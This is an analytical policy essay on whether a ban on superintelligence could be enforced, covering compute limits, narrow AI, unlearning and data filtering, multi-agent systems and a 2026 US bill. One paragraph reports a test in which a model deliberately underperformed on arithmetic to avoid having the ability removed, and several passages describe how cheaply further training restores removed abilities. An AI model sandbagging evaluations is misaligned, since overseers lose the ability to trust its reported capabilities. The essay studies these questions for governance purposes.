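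The gain in that example was modest for such a large increase, and answering every question this way is expensive. The expense is somewhat reassuring if the worry is mass use, but less so for a ban on superintelligence, since a company or government might pay a fortune for the answers to a few important questions. A developer can also train its next model on these slow, expensive answers and get similar quality at lower cost. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the shift towards answer-time computing undermines rules based on training compute.

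### Falling prices are a separate trend

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This isn't the rate at which a compute limit goes out of date, because the limit is set in operations rather than money. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper, companies run models more efficiently or competitors cut their margins, none of which changes how many operations a model's training took.

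The price of a given quality of answer can fall even as training compute rises. Llama 3 8B costs about as much to run as the smallest Llama 2 model, since they are nearly the same size, but it is much better. This is partly because Meta trained it on more than seven times as much data, with nearly nine times as much compute.

Prices also matter to a ban because they determine how many people can afford to break it. Open-weight models increase that number too, since anyone can download them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. These lags don't show how much compute the open-weight developers used, but they suggest that a regulator who discovers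 that the limit was too high would have months, at most, before a comparable model was on thousands of private computers.

### A limit that has to fall

Suppose a legislature bans training runs above 10^25 operations because it believes that a certain dangerous ability begins there. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, then after *t* years the limit must be:

limit = 10^25 ÷ 3^t

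It reaches 10^24 when 3^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. A drafter who mistakenly used the 13-fold price trend would get about eleven months.

The table shows the effect of the slower rate over five years. The last column gives the number of H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, needed to finish a training run at the limit in 30 days.

| Years after the ban | Limit needed (operations) | H100s needed for a 30-day run |
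|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 360 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 40 |

At the start, inspectors would have to watch a few very large data centres. By the fifth year, they would have to watch anyone with five ordinary AI servers. The limit would then be less than half the compute Meta used in 2023 to train the smallest Llama 2, and it would also cover many harmless narrow models, including ESM3.

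Officials could raise the export limits on supercomputers as desktops caught up, because they only wanted to keep a lead. An AI prohibition has to lower its limit as dangerous abilities come to need less computing power, towards the ordinary hardware that the Clinton administration gave up trying to control. Any treaty that caps training compute has the same problem.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody knows how much compute it takes. A cautious legislature could set the first limit far below its best guess. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold safety margin lasts 2.1 years. A strict ban might slow that fall, because researchers often need large experiments to find out which new methods work at scale. It's hard to say by how much, since they also find many improvements with small experiments.

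Politically, lowering a limit looks harder than raising one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Hashim thought the bill too weak, but the investor David Sacks objected that its limit of 10^25 was too low and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Legislators who tried to lower a ban's limit every year would hear that complaint from more companies each time.

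### Proposals for keeping the limit current

Legislators could write a declining limit into the law, much as tax codes adjust for inflation, so that the limit falls without a new vote each year. But they would have to choose the rate in advance. Ho and colleagues' range of halving times runs from five to fourteen months. At fourteen months, a limit of 10^25 would need to fall to about 5 × 10^23 after five years. At five months, it would need to fall to about 2 × 10^21, two hundred times lower. The ban would fail if the limit fell too slowly and would cover much of the software industry if it fell too quickly.

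An agency could correct the rate as evidence came in, if the law let it move fast enough. The FRONTIER Act's timetable would be too slow even if the official could lower the number. It requires a review every two years and then a delay of at least 180 days before a change takes effect. Over two and a half years, a threefold annual change compounds to a factor of nearly 16.

Others would set the limit relative to the largest models of the day. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time rather than fixed ones. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, while a limit defined relative to the largest training run would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A steady number is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff, but a relative limit rises as the leading developers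 spend more on training, so a ban that used one would allow larger and larger models.

Combining the compute limit with capability evaluations is a better fix, close to what Heim and Koessler proposed. Testers evaluate any model above the limit, and the results determine what happens next. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for this kind of flexibility, because it licenses independent organizations to judge the largest developers' safety plans and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models before a company uses them, even internally. Testing can exempt a large model that is harmless, but it would miss a small model that is dangerous, because only models above the limit are tested. Under a ban on development, a full evaluation would also come too late, though testing at intervals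 during training would help if the dangerous abilities appear gradually.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast companies' models grow in capability, or what goes into developing them. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such research would probably speed up algorithmic progress, so a ban would address one cause of the drift. The centre would still need a reliable measure of capability to enforce a limit on growth.

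The last option is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Once a company is covered, it doesn't matter whether its next model is large, distilled or slow to answer. Auditors also already know how to check spending. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. It defines large developers as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, and very large developers as those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending.

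This works well for duties that only rich companies can carry out, such as hiring outside auditors every year, but much less well for a prohibition. At $140 million a run, a company could rent enough computing to pass 10^26 seven times before spending $1 billion. A superintelligence built by a small company would also be no safer than one built by a large company.

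## Whether a model can be built narrow and kept narrow

A law that bans general AI and permits narrow AI assumes that a narrow model will stay narrow. That assumption is safe for a chess program but less obviously safe for a language model, because anyone who has the model can train it further and give it abilities that an inspector never saw. Researchers have recently measured how hard it is to build a strong model with only a few abilities, and how much further training it takes to restore an ability that a developer removed or add one that the developer withheld.

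### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked whether a network can always learn a narrow skill from narrow practice. They used an artificial puzzle in which a small neural network gets a row of 64 ones and zeros and has to decide whether certain positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. Four easy versions each involve four positions, and a hard version involves all sixteen of those positions.

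Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles, 27 learned the hard version within two billion examples. None of another 40 trained only on the hard version learned it. Once a network has learned the easy puzzles, it only needs to combine their four answers, which is no harder than one more easy puzzle, but training on the hard version alone provides no such intermediate steps. Networks with one intermediate layer instead of two have less room to work in stages. Only 19 out of 40 of them learned the hard version, and they learned it more slowly.

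If valuable skills build on each other like this, a company might need general training to make a good narrow model, and a ban on general models would also prevent some narrow ones. Michaud and colleagues note that the best models at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. That is weak evidence on its own, since companies have commercial reasons to sell one model for everything. The researchers call their puzzle fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from text before it can drive.

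A company could instead start with a general model and cut it down by *pruning*, which means deleting parts of a trained network, usually followed by a little more training to repair the damage. In one experiment, researchers taught small networks to solve two unrelated families of puzzles, then deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the ability to solve one family. After some retraining, the networks could often still partly solve the other family, because the same neurons served both. When the researchers added a round of training that pushed the networks to use fewer connections, they could then delete more neurons, and the unwanted skill didn't come back.

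They also pruned the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 to specialize it in the programming language Python. For a given size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a Python model from scratch. But after the repair training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least for Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. The team didn't test what else the pruned model could still do, so the experiment doesn't show whether it was narrow.

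### Specialized models that already work

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction are the best evidence that society could keep many of AI's benefits without general AI. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, learned only from 39 years of weather records. It beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. AlphaFold learned mainly from about 170,000 protein structures determined in the laboratory, and has since predicted more than 200 million. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the company Insilico Medicine used its predictions to develop a possible drug for liver cancer, according to *Role of AI in empowering and redefining the oncology care landscape*.

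Models like these are probably also the most durable kind of narrow AI. GraphCast never learned any language, so further training has no hidden language ability to bring back. Turning it into a chatbot would require nearly all the training a new chatbot needs, at nearly the full cost, so a developer would do better to start from scratch. The European Commission lists weather models among those outside its general-purpose rules, and that exclusion should be easy to maintain.

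The approach has worked best where scientists already had decades of measurements and an agreed way to score an answer. Tutoring, translating and drafting contracts, by contrast, all need language and a good deal of general knowledge. A narrow product for one of those jobs would most likely be a general model that somebody had restricted or cut down, and such restrictions have proved much more fragile.

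### Removing an ability, and getting it back

The easiest way to restrict a model is to train it to refuse certain requests, or to screen its answers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods leave the ability in place. *Unlearning* goes further by training a finished model to do badly at a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities.

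Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why removing a capability from a trained model tends not to last. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. By that test, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did.

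Two models can give the same answers to every question and still differ greatly in how easily somebody could restore a missing ability, so an inspector can't tell them apart by testing their answers alone. The inspector would have to try to retrain the model or get reliable records of how the developer made it.

The same team found a partial remedy, which is to train a fresh network only on the outputs of the model that has unlearned something. The fresh network learns the wanted abilities but not the suppressed one. The strongest version of this method produced a model as durable as one that had never seen the unwanted material, but it took 60 to 80% of the computing needed to train a new model.

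*Filtering* avoids the problem by keeping the material out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, removing documents related to hazardous biology from the data for some of them. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, but just as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on hazardous biology, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps.

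That was a big improvement on earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, later estimated that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They think the real obstacle is collecting good training material, since the test questions and documents they relied on had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. This is a fair point about specialist weapons knowledge, but it doesn't apply to most other abilities, because the material for teaching a model law, history or French is all over the internet.

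Later work has made removal more thorough. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for whole-document filtering. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology. The effect of filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging for using it on much larger models.

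Filtering depends on correct labels, and labelling mistakes are common. Two groups have tried to get round this by training the model to store its knowledge of a subject in one part of the network, which the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

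Roland and colleagues built separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When half the training data had no labels, filtering barely worked. On the forbidden subjects, the filtered model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 85% of the computation, while the model with its modules deleted did as well as one trained with 60%. The researchers tested their method against an adversary with little data, and they expect a better-equipped one to recover part of what they removed. They also warn that no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily.

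In the most recent attempt, *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents and, throughout training, repeatedly pushed the model to get worse at predicting some of them. In a model with about a billion parameters, restoring performance on medical text then took about 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone (2.09 million tokens, up from 0.10 million).

Despite the factor of 20, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion the model read in its original training. By the usual formula for training compute, an H100 chip could do the extra training in about half a minute. These figures somewhat understate the result, because the model regained its ability to predict medical text before it fully regained its ability to answer medical questions. Even after considerably more training, it still answered them worse than the model that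 had only been filtered.

Removal is now many times harder to undo than earlier safeguards were, but undoing it still takes very few resources compared with building the model. A ban has to judge durability by that second comparison, particularly if, like the 2026 US bill, it covers AI that someone could "easily" modify into the forbidden kind.

All of these experiments also removed one subject from a model and left it otherwise general. A company seeking an exemption for narrow AI would instead have to remove nearly everything except one subject. The pruning of Llama for Python comes closest to this, but nobody checked whether the model had lost its knowledge of other subjects.

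### Narrow systems that are dangerous

A model can stay narrow and still be dangerous. In work published in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company took a model meant to design medicines and avoid toxic molecules, and had it look for toxic ones instead. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates. They included the nerve agent VX and others that the model predicted would be more toxic, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a conference report. The researchers made none of them and withheld the details of their method.

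*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer-drug research, concludes that the study showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but not that the new molecules were toxic, since nobody tested them. The weapons researcher Margaret Kosal writes in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that turning a predicted molecule into an actual chemical, and handling it safely, takes advanced chemistry and is harder for a new substance than for a known one. The model made one step of a long process easier, and it had no general ability, so a ban on general AI would not have affected it.

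The 2023 US executive order did try to deal with narrow models of this sort, through its lower reporting limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Several current models are near or above that figure. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in February 2025, drew on a dataset of 8.8 trillion tokens from all domains of life, according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025). The approximate totals are:

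| Model | What it learned from | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues' largest model | Proteins | 5.7 × 10^21 | No |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | DNA | 1 × 10^23 | Borderline |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes |

The limit never applied to Evo 2 because President Trump revoked the order a month before the model's release. The limit also would not have covered the 2022 drug-design model, which was small and worked with chemical structures instead of biological sequences.

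Developers have relied on filtering training data, without a legal duty to do so. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 as its main test case, partly because of that exclusion. ESM3's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for the version they published.

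Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the largest models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Further training on the missing proteins, most of which are in public databases, restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing.

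The change took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or 0.4% of the compute used in the original training. That is far below the one-third threshold at which the European Commission would treat whoever made the change as a new provider.

More encouragingly, the study found that recovery took more resources for larger models, which could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. A model trained without data on certain virus families did poorly mostly on those families and couldn't work them out from the rest. The researchers take this as a reason to control access to the most dangerous data, which may be more practical than controlling every copy of a model. They stress that they measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

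Legislators would therefore need separate rules for dangerous narrow models, based on subject matter and access to data. An exemption that simply declared narrow AI legal could weaken those rules if a court read it as overriding them.

### A model trained only on code

Even with a perfect test for narrowness, lawmakers would have to decide whether inspectors should apply it to the *model* (the trained network), the *system* (the model plus the software and tools around it), or customers' *use* of the system.

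Suppose a company trains a large model on nothing except computer code and claims the exemption. Two readers of its plans would probably agree on what the training data was, but would be less likely to agree on what the model will be able to do. Public code contains many comments and manuals in ordinary English, as well as programs that calculate taxes, play chess or simulate chemistry. Models learn from such incidental material. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from stray French sentences in them.

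Code is also an unusual speciality because a program can do almost any task a computer can do. A coding model that doesn't know how to play chess may be able to write a program that does. The model might therefore look narrow when tested on its own, but not when it can run the code it writes.

An inspector can learn little from a model's use, since "writing software" covers both building a harmless website and writing the training code for a superintelligence. The law should require inspectors to start with the model itself and test it on tasks unrelated to that use, to see how far its abilities extend. They should then repeat the tests with the model connected to a computer. This would catch most disguised general models, but only after they had been trained.

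### General ability from narrow parts

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many separate services rather than a single all-purpose agent. Each would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a part, and some would develop new services. Together they could do nearly anything a superintelligence could, although no single one would be general.

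People have drawn opposite conclusions from this picture. Michaud and colleagues cite it to support the hope that many narrow tools would leave people in control. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, worry that general AI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general, and they cite this picture as a precedent.

The paper gives the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends, then combines the results. None of the agents could have produced the report alone. The paper predicts that such arrangements will spread for ordinary commercial reasons, because cheap specialist agents are good enough for most jobs and companies are adopting common standards that let agents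 exchange work.

A ban that inspects one model at a time has the same weakness as the export rules that rated one computer at a time. Both can miss what the parts can do together. For example, an ordinary office chatbot, general but no better than a competent person, could be connected to a hundred specialized programs, each better than any human at its own task. Every part is legal, but the combination might outperform people in a hundred fields, which is close to how the proposed bans define superintelligence.

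Missing knowledge also matters less in such a system. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question about hazardous biology, the models answered well despite never having learned the subject. A search tool could supply the same passage. The researchers reasonably add that a person could use the search tool without the model, so the model may add little.

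Here the law has to look at the whole system, which is much harder to define than a model. The parts may belong to different companies, and someone may connect them long after each developer got approval. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve, across enough fields to count as general, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of work. They concede that there may be no clear moment when general ability arrives. It could build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone adds a better coordinator and changes nothing else. A regulator could hardly tell a developer in advance whether such a change would be a crime, and would need access to traffic between companies to find out afterwards.

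The paper makes its argument without an experiment, and it may overstate how narrow the parts would be. The researchers note that the agents in such a system can be copies of a single language model with different instructions and tools. As long as the coordinator has to be a capable general model, testing models would still catch the most important part of the system. The loophole would become serious if a coordinator could be simple, or if the agents could organize themselves without one, which the researchers consider possible.

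### A general model behind a narrow product

The last hard case, a general model sold as a tax adviser, is the most common commercially. The product is narrow if judged by its use, but the underlying model is a general chatbot instructed to discuss only tax.

Judging a tax assistant by its use works for ordinary consumer protection, since a customer mainly needs the tax advice to be correct, but it doesn't work for a ban, because instructing a model to talk only about tax doesn't remove any of its abilities. A determined customer may be able to talk the model out of the instruction, and the developer's own staff can simply remove it. The EU's definition handles this case well because it applies to a model regardless of how the provider sells it.

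Removable modules complicate the case. Roland and colleagues produced models with five different sets of abilities from one training run, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. A developer could delete a module before publishing a model, so that the published file lacked it. An inspector could fairly treat that file as a different model and test how easily further training restores the deleted ability. If the developer only switches the module off for certain customers, the ability is still on its servers, where a thief could copy it or an employee could switch it back on. A ban on development would therefore have to apply to the complete model, even if no customer ever got to use it.

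## The 2026 US bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning some AI models even if no customer ever uses them. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system, and that a company's internal use would count as deployment. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to the ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but prosecutors have no test for a prohibited AI system as simple as weighing plutonium.

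### Three bans and a pause

| Layer | What it covers | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Permanent ban |
| Disempowerment | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| Precursors | AI with a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence; the bill lists six | Ban |
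| Computing power | AI trained with 10^25 operations or more | Pause, then a federal charter for each company |

Accounts differ on how the bill's precursor layer treats a system's ability to change its own functions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, calls this ability a warning sign to watch for. Reason, which quotes the bill's text, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe a prohibition. A bill's text takes precedence over any summary of it, so prohibition is probably the right reading.

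The pause is the easiest layer to apply because engineers can estimate training compute from their plans, although the fixed limit will become a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. As Stan describes it, the pause applies regardless of a model's purpose. The largest version of the DNA model Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, so the pause would cover a successor trained with five times as much compute. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Today's protein and weather models are well below the limit, but any above it would need an exemption.

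The end of the pause is harder to predict because it depends on when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts empty, and one who wanted the pause to end sooner could declare a small office fully staffed. After the pause, according to Roll Call, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release. This process would let officials correct a badly placed line case by case, as export licensing does and the permanent bans would not.

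### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

In their 3 September summary, Sanders and Casar would have banned AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced three weeks later, as Stan reports it, covers AI that exceeds human performance in most of them. Suppose a court divided human thinking into 100 domains and considered three invented systems:

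| System | 3 September wording | 23 September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people in all 100 domains | Banned | Legal |
| Better than people in 45, worse in 55 | Banned, if 45 is a "broad range" | Legal |
| Better than people in 55, useless in 45 | Banned | Banned |

The system in the top row could well be the most dangerous of the three. A company with one AI system that could do research as well as its human staff could run many copies of it. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the British research centre GovAI, estimates that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. The new performance definition does not cover that system, so the sponsors would have to stop it with the precursor list or the pause.

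The older wording had the opposite fault, because it might have covered products already on sale. If a company had advertised a model as AGI, a prosecutor could have quoted the advertisement as evidence that the model matched people across a broad range of tasks. The advertisement would prove much less under the later wording, which allows models that only match people.

The September summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The Stan and Roll Call accounts of the introduced bill don't mention that clause. If the sponsors dropped it, a developer could stop training just below the forbidden level and let its customers do the rest. If they kept it, a court would have to decide what counts as easy, and many of the modifications that researchers have tested cost less than a laptop.

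### Which domains and which people

To decide whether an AI system "exceeds" people in "most" domains, a court would first need a list of domains. It could start with the ten components of cognition in *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks in two components (reading and writing, and mathematics) and partial marks in seven, so it reached the level of a well-educated adult in two of the ten domains.

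An average score and a count of domains can rank the same systems in opposite orders. A model with full marks in six of ten domains and zero in the other four would average 60% and have reached the human level in most domains. A model that scored 90% in every domain would have a higher average but wouldn't have reached the human level in any. Most people would call the second model more capable, but only the first could come under a rule that counts domains.

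The scoring scheme also stops at the level of an educated adult, because it was meant to show when AI reaches that level. It can't show whether a system is past that level, or by how much. It could have worked for the 3 September wording, under which "match" was enough, but the introduced bill needs a scale that continues past the human level.

A different list would give a different answer. The US Labor Department's occupational database describes more than 900 occupations, and a court that counted those would reach a different conclusion about what "most" means than one that counted school subjects. The bill's phrase "domains or tasks" makes counting harder, because software engineering could be one domain or several hundred tasks. Whoever writes the list decides how much weight programming gets relative to, say, looking after a toddler.

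The choice of which humans to compare AI against probably matters even more, and researchers already disagree about it. Models on sale in 2026 may already outperform a typical adult in most academic subjects, but they would probably be legal if the standard were the best specialist in each field. "Human cognitive performance" could even mean what a team of specialists can do together, which would set the threshold higher still.

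One strength of the definition is that its human-level line won't go out of date the way a compute limit does, because people's unaided abilities change slowly. The line would move only if courts compared AI with people using AI, whose abilities improve with every new model.

### Floors and ceilings

Even with an agreed list and an agreed group of people, a court would have to decide whether to judge a system by its best work or its worst. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, shows how much the two can differ. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading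 images.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide its failures on easy tasks. A developer on trial would argue that a system that fails questions people find easy can't exceed human performance, while the prosecutor would point to the hardest problems it had solved. For the purposes of a ban, the prosecutor has the better argument, because a system that can design a pathogen is just as dangerous if it misreads pictures. But the upper limit of a system's ability is harder to establish than its failures. A good result shows that it can do at least that well, while a bad one may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

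A model may also score lower on a test than it could. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a testing group, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and documents showing that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove that ability. Its accuracy dropped from 99% to 34%. The setting was artificial, but a statute that ordered the destruction of any system above a certain score would create a similar situation.

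### The power to disempower humanity

The second permanent ban covers any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, regardless of its test scores. It needs no list of domains and would cover even a narrow system if it were that dangerous. It is defined by the danger the sponsors fear, so it is unlikely to go out of date.

This test is very hard to apply to a particular model, though, because the answer also depends on how many copies are running and on the rest of the world. A model that could do little harm today might do a great deal once more factories, banks and power grids were connected to AI agents, even if the model itself hadn't changed. So two engineers who agreed on every detail of a system's design could still disagree about whether it could overpower a government.

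Outside evaluators with unusual access have struggled with an easier question than the one inspectors would face under this bill. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* calls the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and METR wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review is only indirect evidence about a capability test, because it covered overall risk, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Still, an inspector under this bill would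 have to reach a firmer conclusion than METR did and defend it in court.

Casar has used a third definition in interviews. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a transcript excerpt, he describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that "it goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This definition depends on whether people can control the AI, which may well be the right concern, rather than on whether it outperforms them. A superhuman system with a reliable off switch would therefore be legal, while a simple computer worm that nobody could stop would count as superintelligence, unless "so powerful" rules it out.

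Judges often rely on a word's ordinary meaning when a definition leaves gaps, but that would help less and less here because "superintelligence" is increasingly used for AI in general. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, now uses the phrase for its AI work in general on its page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017 and revised that same month.

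### An argument against outcome-based definitions

The lawyer Katalina Hernández argued in 2025 that legislators shouldn't define forbidden AI by the outcomes they fear. Premise by premise, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A prohibition has to tell people beforehand what they may not do.
2. An outcome-based definition picks out forbidden systems by what they would bring about, such as the loss of human control.
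3. Nobody can reliably tell from a system's design, or from tests before release, whether it would bring that about.
4. So a developer can't know whether it is breaking the law, and a prosecutor can't prove that it did until the disaster has happened, when punishment is useless.
5. Legislators should therefore name things that somebody can check in advance, such as particular abilities, design features or amounts of computing.

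One reply to the first premise is that criminal law already punishes people for creating risks they couldn't measure exactly, as with reckless driving. American courts have also accepted that requiring prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind can save wording that might otherwise be too vague. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that admits it can't tell whether its next model will be prohibited could arguably be guilty as soon as training starts. This answers the objection about proof but strengthens the objection about fair warning.

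Supporters of the bill could also say that the second premise doesn't apply to it. The bill covers systems *able* to disempower humanity, so the crime is complete once such a system exists, before any catastrophe. They would be right about the wording, but it only helps if somebody can detect the ability, so the dispute returns to the third premise.

That premise is false in aviation. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be extremely improbable, which their guidance defines as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers can show this before an airliner carries passengers, because they know how often each part fails and can calculate how failures combine. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for a loss of control, so the third premise looks sound for now, though better science could overturn it.

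Legislators can combine a broad definition with a list of checkable features. A list goes out of date and invites evasion, as European seed producers showed, but a broad definition doesn't have those problems. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical that its holder doesn't intend for a permitted purpose, and separate schedules name the chemicals that inspectors look for. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only in 2019, but the convention had always banned their use as weapons. Sanders and Casar's bill similarly has a broad definition of superintelligence and a list of precursors, so how well it works depends on how well they wrote the list.

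### Precursors that AI already shows

The bill is not very well written. It lists six abilities, any one of which would make an AI system illegal. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The others include getting round restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

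Reason's best argument relies on the sponsors' own claims. When they announced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law on the day it took effect, and the bill would ban current AI. Some supporters might welcome that, but the bill's title describes a ban on superintelligence.

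The trait about research is the most important because it addresses a system that equals people without exceeding them. GovAI reports that AI did 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The bill's wording could mean that a system doing a quarter of the work has the capacity to automate research, or that a system automates the *process* only when it does all of the work.

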